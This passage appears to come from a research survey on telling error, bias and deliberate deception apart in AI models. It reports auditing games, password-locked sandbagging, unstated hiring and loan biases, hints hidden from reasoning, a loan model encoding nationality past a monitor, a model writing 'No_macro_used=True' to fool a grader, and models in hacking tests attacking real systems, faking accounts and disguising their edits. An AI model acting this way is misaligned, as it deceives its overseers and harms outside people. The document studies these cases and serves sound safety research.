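Auditing games test the weak hope more directly. One group plants a flaw in a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. An early game at Anthropic in 2025 used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden objective of exploiting reward models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective. Cooney and colleagues consider the evidence of belief for this model some of the strongest in the field, because the model also exploited reward-model biases that were held back during its training. AI agents later audited a similar model with natural language autoencoders.

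People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that has ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour in four ways and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The three best tools used only the target's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the target. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the target continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it completed an answer that someone else had begun.

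Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and only on some models. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate overall, to 22.3%, because the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, which misled the agent.

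Internal tools sometimes made a clear difference. The agent discovered that one model was sceptical of AI regulation but not of other regulation in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it also succeeded in 15 runs with each of two outside tools. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that merely returned the expected test results. The autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which were a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right evidence but the investigator doesn't make good use of it. A more capable agent might therefore get more out of the internal tools.

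To succeed in this game, an agent only has to identify what a model does, for example that it invents citations about AI safety, without explaining why. Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, would count as biases unless someone showed that the model had a purpose.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the original versions of the survey's Taboo, Secret Side Constraint and Gender Secret families. A smaller language model then had to guess the specific piece of knowledge each model was hiding, with or without various tools.

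When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods again used only the model's inputs and outputs. The researchers either began the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is:", or had it write the user's side of the conversation. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Reading the activations helped in both cases, but less. No method worked well for the secret word, although the success rate rose when the researchers combined the input-output methods with a request for the word in another language.

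In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a gender model's activations contained strong signs of "female" while it denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers suggest that internal methods often failed on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret. If so, a detector would find no secret in the activations during some denials, and it would be hard to call every such denial a lie.

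In an earlier draft of this work, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models only on material related to their secrets, which biased the activations towards those secrets and made internal methods look unrealistically good on the Taboo models. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results from auditing games can vary a lot with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with ones that arise naturally.

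### Sandbagging or inability

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. It matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. An investigator who sees a low score has to work out whether the model lacked the ability or deliberately held back. This is similar to working out whether an invented citation was an error or a deliberate deviation.

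*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams at the AI Security Institute. The red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and their improvement with the password showed that they had the ability. The other three performed normally, though two had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and had a small model it knew to be honest for comparison.

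In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three normal models and declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was also sandbagging. One of the normal models was the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected it to be more capable and gave a 95% probability that it was sandbagging, although the rules of the game probably encouraged exaggerated confidence.

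The team would have guessed somewhat better had it relied on the probes, but it did not trust them enough. The probes, similar in design to Apollo's, gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests, and those scores fell when someone supplied the password. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for whether Cedar's answers were correct, so the probes were not simply detecting wrong answers. This makes it one of the few results to separate sandbagging from error. But the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives, and they gave Oak no higher scores when it was sandbagging than when it was not. In tic-tac-toe, they tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

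In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a test problem and measured whether it improved on the rest of the test. The idea is that one example can unlock an existing ability but is unlikely to teach a new one. Cedar improved greatly, and the team identified it with 96% confidence. The team also correctly cleared one of the normal models but changed its mind about Oak, so it finished with two of the five correct. It had run out of time to train Oak on the one test where Oak underperformed. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

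That is much more than the 13 points Oak gained from its password, so the training had done more than remove the sandbagging. Normal models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the honest comparison model gained 10 on a reasoning test. A model can fail to use an ability it has for innocent reasons, perhaps because it misreads the format or approaches the problem in the wrong way. A large improvement after one example is therefore evidence that the model already had the ability, but it does not show that the model had been holding back.

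Even the two sandbagging models may not have underperformed deliberately. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given the models "behavioural reflexes" without any understanding of the strategy behind them. They suggest that a model that knew it was sandbagging might be easier to catch with probes or questions. They add that real sandbaggers might also lack this self-knowledge, or might resist the training that exposed these two.

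For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself, which removed the sandbagging in every case they tried. This gives developers a more trustworthy measure of what a model can do, without their having to establish why it scored poorly before. However, they think developers still need to know whether models are sandbagging to decide how to respond.

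## Experiments on bias and unstated influences

Bias is the easiest of the three causes to demonstrate. Researchers can change one detail that should not matter, such as the name on a CV, and see whether the answer changes. It is harder to find out whether a network is only biased or also represents the bias as something to hide. Models usually leave such influences out of their written reasoning, and the omission looks the same in both cases.

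### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants using real CVs, changing only the signals of race and gender, mainly the names. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. This seemed to work when the prompt gave little other context: the four open models they tested showed race and gender gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

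They then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then showed gaps of up to 12 points. In the open model Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's careers page made little difference, so those phrases do not explain the direction of the bias.

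Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasoning of three commercial models for keywords, had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which in one scenario selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decisions on 63 CVs depended on the demographic signal, but this never appeared in its stated reasoning.

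To find the bias inside the open models, the researchers averaged the activations for inputs that signalled one group and subtracted the average for the other. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u for race and another for gender at each layer. They then moved every activation vector v to a neutral point along each direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along the direction. If those averages are 4 and 2, then b is 3, and the edit moves a CV at 3.8 and a CV at 2.1 both to 3. The edit leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged.

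The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from short artificial scenarios, but they also worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network (Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, versus Georgetown and Emory). The directions therefore probably represent something close to race itself, not just a handful of names. The edit also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

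The paired CVs show that the attribute changed the decisions, and the edit shows that an internal representation of the attribute carried the effect. Together they are strong evidence of bias, but little evidence either way about intent. The prompts had told the models not to consider race, so the decisions departed from the request. For the departure to be deliberate, a model would also have to represent a reason for it. It might instead tend to rate some CVs more favourably, or be overcorrecting for discrimination described in its training text. Removing the information about race would close the gap under all three explanations, because each depends on that information.

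A more informative experiment would look for a representation of "this is discrimination" or "leave this out" in the model as it writes its reasons, then test whether altering that representation changes what the model discloses. Karvonen and Marks also used different models for the two parts of the argument, examining the reasoning of commercial models and editing the activations of open ones.

### Searching for biases that nobody specified

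Auditors can test only for the biases they think of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases. One language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might matter, and another writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute. If the attribute has no effect, the tested model's decision should flip about as often in one direction as in the other. The method reports a bias when the decision flips significantly more often in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the flips.

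They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion than when it gave a majority one, a net difference of about 93 approvals over 2,500 applications. In one pair with identical finances, the model reasoned that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem in one version and that their creditworthiness outweighed the debts in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. The search also found biases that earlier manual audits had missed, such as a preference for Spanish speakers for a job that did not ask for Spanish.

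To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply various biases, either openly or without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method detected 85% of the hidden biases and flagged none of the open ones. It therefore does not distinguish a bias that a model was told to hide from one that it left out without being told to. This is not a defect for the method's purpose, because an unstated influence makes the written reasoning a poor guide whether or not the omission is deliberate.

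A model can also mention an attribute without admitting its influence. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics far more than the other models, but when assessing loans it sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a dismissal as a mention, so it may miss a bias that the model has denied.

### Planted hints

Hiring decisions have no answer key, so it is hard to say what honest reasoning would have looked like. Hint experiments are simpler because they use multiple-choice questions with known answers. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

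Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, which had such training, described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without it.

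Anthropic's study later that year, which used six kinds of hint, was less encouraging. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1's share was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model.

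One model thus has published disclosure rates of 39%, 59% and about 75%. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the online version of the model may have changed, and the judge may have had a looser standard. The rate depends heavily on the judge. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of all cases, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models found one in 82.6% of the same cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Readers therefore learn little about a model from a single disclosure rate unless they also know which hint and judge were used.

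The differences between kinds of hint are better evidence about concealment. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and a tip about the automatic grader 77.7% of the time. They acknowledged a professor's opinion only 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5% of the time. If models generally left hints out to avoid getting into trouble, the stolen answer key should be near the bottom of this list. Safety training may have taught them to comment on anything that looks improper, while an expert's opinion or an earlier answer sways them without their mentioning it. This pattern counts against concealment as the usual reason for leaving hints out, though it doesn't rule it out in particular cases.

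Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the models' reasoning with their final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words related to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is usually a short argument for the chosen option, and most such arguments leave out how the writer arrived at it. Users who see only the answer are still less likely to learn that a hint may have influenced it.

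### When the hint takes work to use

A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but may need to write out its working to follow a complicated one. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that this need makes the most demanding kinds of misbehaviour easier to monitor, and supported the claim with tests on Gemini. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the tests on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used questions each model could usually answer correctly, so that it would be less likely to follow the hint merely because it did not know the answer.

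The simple hint gave the wrong answer in a tag above the question. The complex hint encoded it in a calculation such as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which stands for option C.

The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For the simple hint, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For the complex hint, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the complex hint fairly often, but nearly always showed its working.

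Dhoot and colleagues also measured how accurately each model could decode a hint when forced to answer at once, across five types of puzzle. Even when a model could have decoded the hint silently, it usually wrote out the decoding. Most models therefore seem to write out their working, and so disclose the hint, from habit and not only when they have to. Training could presumably weaken that habit.

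The developers of the open model OLMo-3 published versions from several stages of training, which helps show where such habits come from. After supervised training on example answers, the model followed simple hints 19% of the time and did not acknowledge them in 43% of those cases. It often worked out the right answer, pointed out that the tag gave a different one, and openly switched to the tagged answer, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, the model followed hints 15% of the time but left 57% of those unacknowledged, and it tended to rework its derivation until it reached the hinted option. The final stage reduced hint-following to 10% but did not significantly change how often the model acknowledged the hints it followed.

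The reworked derivations look more deceptive than openly giving up. But the change came from ordinary training on preferred answers, and raters or graders may prefer confident solutions to confused ones. The study covers only one family of models, but it shows how a model could learn to write tidy justifications without aiming to mislead anyone.

### Three graphs of a sum

The steps a network writes out can also look the same whether or not it did the calculation. In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to compare how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled three arithmetic problems.

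In the first case, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by five and round down. It wrote that the square root was 0.8, and the graph showed that it reached this value through the square root of 64, so the written step matched a step inside the network.

The second problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not reliably calculate without a tool. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a value. The graph showed no sign that the model had calculated the cosine, though the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed. They described the model as "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

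The third problem used the same cosine, but the user mentioned having worked it out by hand and got 4. This time the graph ran backwards. The model's value for the cosine depended on the user's 4 and on the multiplication by five that was still to come. Since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by five and confirmed the user's answer. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76 and the correct answer is 3.)

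The three pieces of working have much the same form, and "0.8" appears in two of them, but the number has a different source each time. The model actually calculated the first answer. The second combined an error with a habit of filling gaps, as invented citations typically do. In the third, the user's suggestion biased a step that the model presented as independent. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that examining a network's internals can distinguish causes that its text does not.

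The third case comes closest to deliberate deviation, since the user wanted a check and the model worked towards a target. But the graph shows only how the model got the number, which doesn't establish that the deviation was deliberate. A network trained to predict text could learn to treat a stated answer as a clue, because in most text, people who say they have worked something out are roughly right. Three prompts and one model are also too few to show how common each pattern is.

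### Telling influenced answers from coincidence

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to look for something similar on a larger scale, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They called an answer "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. The reasoning text can be nearly identical in both cases, and they kept only cases in which it did not appear to mention the hint.

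Probes applied at the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5-nano did from reading the full text. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. In a harder version of the early test, which also included cases where the model would resist the hint, their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82. For some answers, therefore, the network's state indicates the outcome before the written reasoning starts.

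In one test on Qwen-3-8B, a probe could also identify which option the hint had named. It was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and right 95% of the time near the end. Information about the hint seems to return as the model produces an answer. However, the probes could often recover the hint even when the model did not follow it, so finding the hint in the activations does not show that the model used it.

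Mirtaheri and Belkin created a hint for every option of every question. A model that usually answers correctly will mostly be "aligned" when the hint is correct and "motivated" when it is wrong, so a probe could score well partly by detecting whether the hinted option is correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and that they have not tested whether the features their probes rely on cause the behaviour. Even a perfect version of this detector would separate influence from coincidence but still put bias and deliberate deviation in the same category.

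### The loan summaries: reflex or concealment?

The loan model that Smith and colleagues found hard to classify comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which tests a way of training models without encouraging them to exploit their rewards over several steps. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised a loan application, then had to accept or reject the applicant after seeing only its own summary.

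The researchers generated the applications so that nationality would be irresistible. The "right" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

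A second model read each summary and deducted up to 1 point for any reference to nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The summary conveyed nationality through its tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her finances as healthy when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English.

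Several details suggest that the model was not trying to hide nationality from the monitor, although its behaviour looks that way. The prompts mentioned neither nationality nor the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model gained points for discussing nationality, but it still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. If so, the monitor's penalty did not cause the omission.

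In another test, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a copy of Gemini that had not had this training. Early on, this copy could pick up the slant almost as well as the trained model, as any reader might when a summary sounds gloomy. Later, the trained model did considerably better, which suggests that the two steps had developed their own convention. This is more like a secret code, but training rewarded the two steps jointly for correct decisions, which could teach one step to write the code and the other to read it without either representing it as secret.

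Smith and colleagues would guess that the slant is a reflex, given how narrow the training was, but they think it would take further investigation to tell. For the loan model, the earlier tests of deliberate deviation might look like this:

| Change | Expected if the slant is a reflex | Expected if the model is concealing nationality |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt says the decision-maker will also see the full application | The summary stays slanted | The slant weakens, because the reader no longer needs it |
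| The prompt says nationality is a permitted factor and summaries may discuss it | The slant stays, and nationality may still go unmentioned | The summary mentions nationality openly |
| The prompt says this lender prefers English applicants | The slant stays the same | The slant reverses |
| Researchers suppress any internal representation of disapproval or of being checked | Little effect | Nationality appears in the summary |

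A slant that persisted through all four changes would be good evidence of a reflex, though heavy training can also make a model unresponsive to its prompt. Evidence of concealment would be strongest if the behaviour changed in several of these tests and the internal change had an effect that random changes of the same size did not.

It is also unclear what the model had been asked to do. Farquhar and colleagues wanted decisions that ignored nationality, but they expressed this only through the monitor's penalty. In the prompt, they asked the model to give the factors most relevant to a good decision and not to comment on what the decision should be. A slanted summary arguably breaks the second instruction. But the prompt didn't include the rule against using nationality, so it is hard to say that the model represented the rule and decided to break it.

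### A trainer's purpose and a model's purpose

The researchers who designed the loan model's data intended the model to be biased, as their dataset and reward make clear. It does not follow that the model has the same intention. No one is known to have designed the hiring biases, yet they look much the same in the models' behavior.

Gemma's secret biases in the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues are a different case, because the model was instructed in the prompt to hide them. It could represent that aim and may have acted on it, but if so it was following instructions, like a model that lies on request.

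The distinction matters when people have to decide who is responsible. Suppose a developer quietly rewarded an assistant for citing one publisher's journals, and the assistant began to invent papers in them. The developer would have misled readers on purpose, but the network might contain only an unusually strong association between requests for sources and that publisher's titles. The training data, the reward code and the company's emails would be much better evidence of the developer's intent than the activations. Activations would help establish whether the network also represented the aim, for example by favouring the publisher only where doing so would benefit the publisher. A network could also acquire an aim that nobody intended. The company's records would then show no wrongdoing, and the evidence would have to come from the network and its behaviour.

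## Case reports from frontier models

When a model misbehaves during ordinary development or testing, investigators have to infer the cause from the transcript, the activations and further runs of the same model, because nobody planted one deliberately. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published several such investigations in 2026.

### Four findings from pre-release audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, in pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers looked for themes that recurred across many tokens and then sought other kinds of evidence.

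Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred from faint hints that the user's first language was not English, and had become fixated on the idea. The mention of vodka in one prompt does not seem to have triggered the Russian reply, because the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts that each switched to a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the model used it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

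The fixation seemed too strong for the prompts to explain. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. A model trained on them would learn to guess which language an English prompt was "really" in, which is a bias with no apparent aim. The diagnosis is unusually well supported because the descriptions led to a prediction about the training data, which exists independently of the model. Retraining without the faulty examples would show whether they were the whole cause.

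The next case looked more like deception. Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. It might have misread the tool's output, trusted its own arithmetic out of habit, or knowingly presented its own answer as the tool's.

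According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to it. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model wrote the misreported number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and its final answer drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the one it had worked out itself.

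Misreading therefore looks unlikely, and a bias towards the model's own calculation explains the number fairly well. The bias doesn't fully explain why the model, if it had registered the discrepancy, didn't mention it in the next sentence, and the evidence leaves that question open.

In another audit case, Opus 4.6 behaved well, but possibly because it recognised that it was being tested. In this standard safety test, the model reads that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. However, a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model recognised the test, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real engineer.

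To measure such awareness across many transcripts, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each one and counted the transcript as "aware" if an AI grader flagged any of them. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of descriptions, and its mistakes were independent, the share of transcripts that it counted as aware by accident would be

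1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

This is another reason to compare conditions instead of relying on a single share. As expected, the share was higher in tests than in real use. In Kyle's case, it is unclear whether suspicion changed the model's decision, because the model might have refused to blackmail him anyway.

The most serious suspected case comes from a training transcript of Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, but the model's output contained none of this reasoning. If the descriptions are right, the model engaged in strategic deception, because it represented the rule, broke it and tried to make the grader believe it had not.

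However, the line might also be a habit, if training had rewarded scripts that included a statement of compliance. The activation verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could have inferred a trick from the macro and the line next to it, as a human reader might. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied unspoken reasoning about grading in a different model, Opus 4.6, using the request for an odd number described earlier. That experiment shows that a represented reward can change an answer, but not that this line was meant for a grader. A more direct check would be to tell the model that nobody will grade the script, rerun the macro task, and see whether the line disappears.

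### Anthropic's first account of its cybersecurity incidents

The most detailed investigations concern tests of hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the real internet.

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that three models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model had written early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself it was in a simulation. An internal research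 model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs a test). In effect, it diagnosed error, since the models had done what the test asked while holding a false belief they got from the prompt. The evidence that they held this belief came mainly from their written reasoning. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

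### The September reassessment

In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic changed its diagnosis and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness. In August, it had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, in transcripts that its first scan had missed.

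The investigators also interrupted the transcripts to ask the models questions, edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points (a method called resampling), and examined the models' activations. They still trusted the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

In one test of Mythos 5, investigators showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies that had not seen the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had described only 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. The model could evidently recognise the signs when it saw them in isolation.

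This comparison is not quite fair to the model, because the original run began with a statement that there was no internet access. A strong starting belief can justify dismissing a few contrary signs. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(sign | real) / P(sign | simulated)

Suppose the odds that the environment is real start at 1 to 99, and each sign that it is real is twice as likely in a real system as in a simulation. One sign raises the probability only from 1% to about 2%, but ten independent signs raise it to about 91%. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, so its conclusion could have changed at many points. But a good simulation is designed to produce realistic signs, which makes each sign weaker evidence that the environment is real.

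The resampling results are harder to explain as a reasonable mistake. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, the investigators added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. If it had acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

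The belief did matter when the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet. The model then never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt about this as permission to continue.

The model's answers to questions were also inconsistent. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% later in the run and then almost to zero. It acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read (27%, against 13%). When it admitted possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

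Anthropic considered the evidence from activations only weakly suggestive. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the descriptions of its activations contained signs that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. It detected words such as "probably" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

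These results might reflect unspoken doubt. But the verbaliser could have drawn its own conclusion from a realistic web address, as the fresh copies of Mythos 5 did. Some descriptions of the model's answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic notes that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading or that it had a goal beyond the assigned task. The investigation made simple error a less likely explanation but did not establish deliberate deviation.

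### Motivated reasoning

The remaining possibility is motivated reasoning, in which a model notes that an action is wrong and then reasons its way into taking it. Anthropic used this term for these incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, but mostly called it "biased reasoning" in the September assessment.

People do something similar when they want to drive home after a party and persuade themselves that they are sober. They are wrong about a fact and may be sincere, but they would probably judge a friend in the same state correctly. The false belief resembles an error, while the influence of the goal resembles deliberate deviation. For a model, the defining test is whether convenience changes the conclusion when the evidence stays the same:

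P(concludes "simulated" | evidence, convenient) > P(concludes "simulated" | same evidence, inconvenient)

The research model's behavior gives some support for this account. After its target shut down partway through the challenge, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy that saw each item separately read 66% that way. When the investigators replayed the period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. When asked about this afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

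The investigators also gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up in every run from the point where its target shut down, which suggests that pressure to finish had contributed to the attack. But the experiment measured whether the model gave up, not whether it became more accurate about the internet, so it tests the definition only indirectly.

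The replays also undermined the most encouraging part of the July account, which was that the research model stopped after recognising a real company. When the investigators reran the model from the moment of recognition, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

Two possible explanations require no motive, and either would make this case a bias. The model may just have been continuing the pattern in its context. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. The model may also have learned to assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations.

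To separate motive from habit, researchers could give the model a task it can complete only if its surroundings are real, such as sending a message to an actual customer. A model that calls environments simulated out of habit would still do so, while one whose reasoning is motivated should find reasons to think the customer is real.

Opus 4.7 needs a different diagnosis because it described the company as real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also described itself as authorised to access the company's system. A record that the company had existed for years made little difference to its behaviour, since it already treated the company as real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which it interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

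A mistaken belief about permission fits these results well. But whenever the investigators asked the model who had given permission, it answered that nobody had. The model had the information to correct the mistake but had almost never considered the question, so negligence may be a better description than innocent error.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In a separate test, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave the models internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer did not accept the code, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that investigators found no real-world harm. In its October assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions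 in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

The Record quotes the Institute's initial description of "potentially deceptive behaviors", which the Institute said people should interpret with caution. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, adds that the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when its code came under public scrutiny. The fake accounts and the edits were very probably attempts to mislead someone. But the model called the maintainer a "persona", and deceiving a character in an exercise is different from deceiving a real person.

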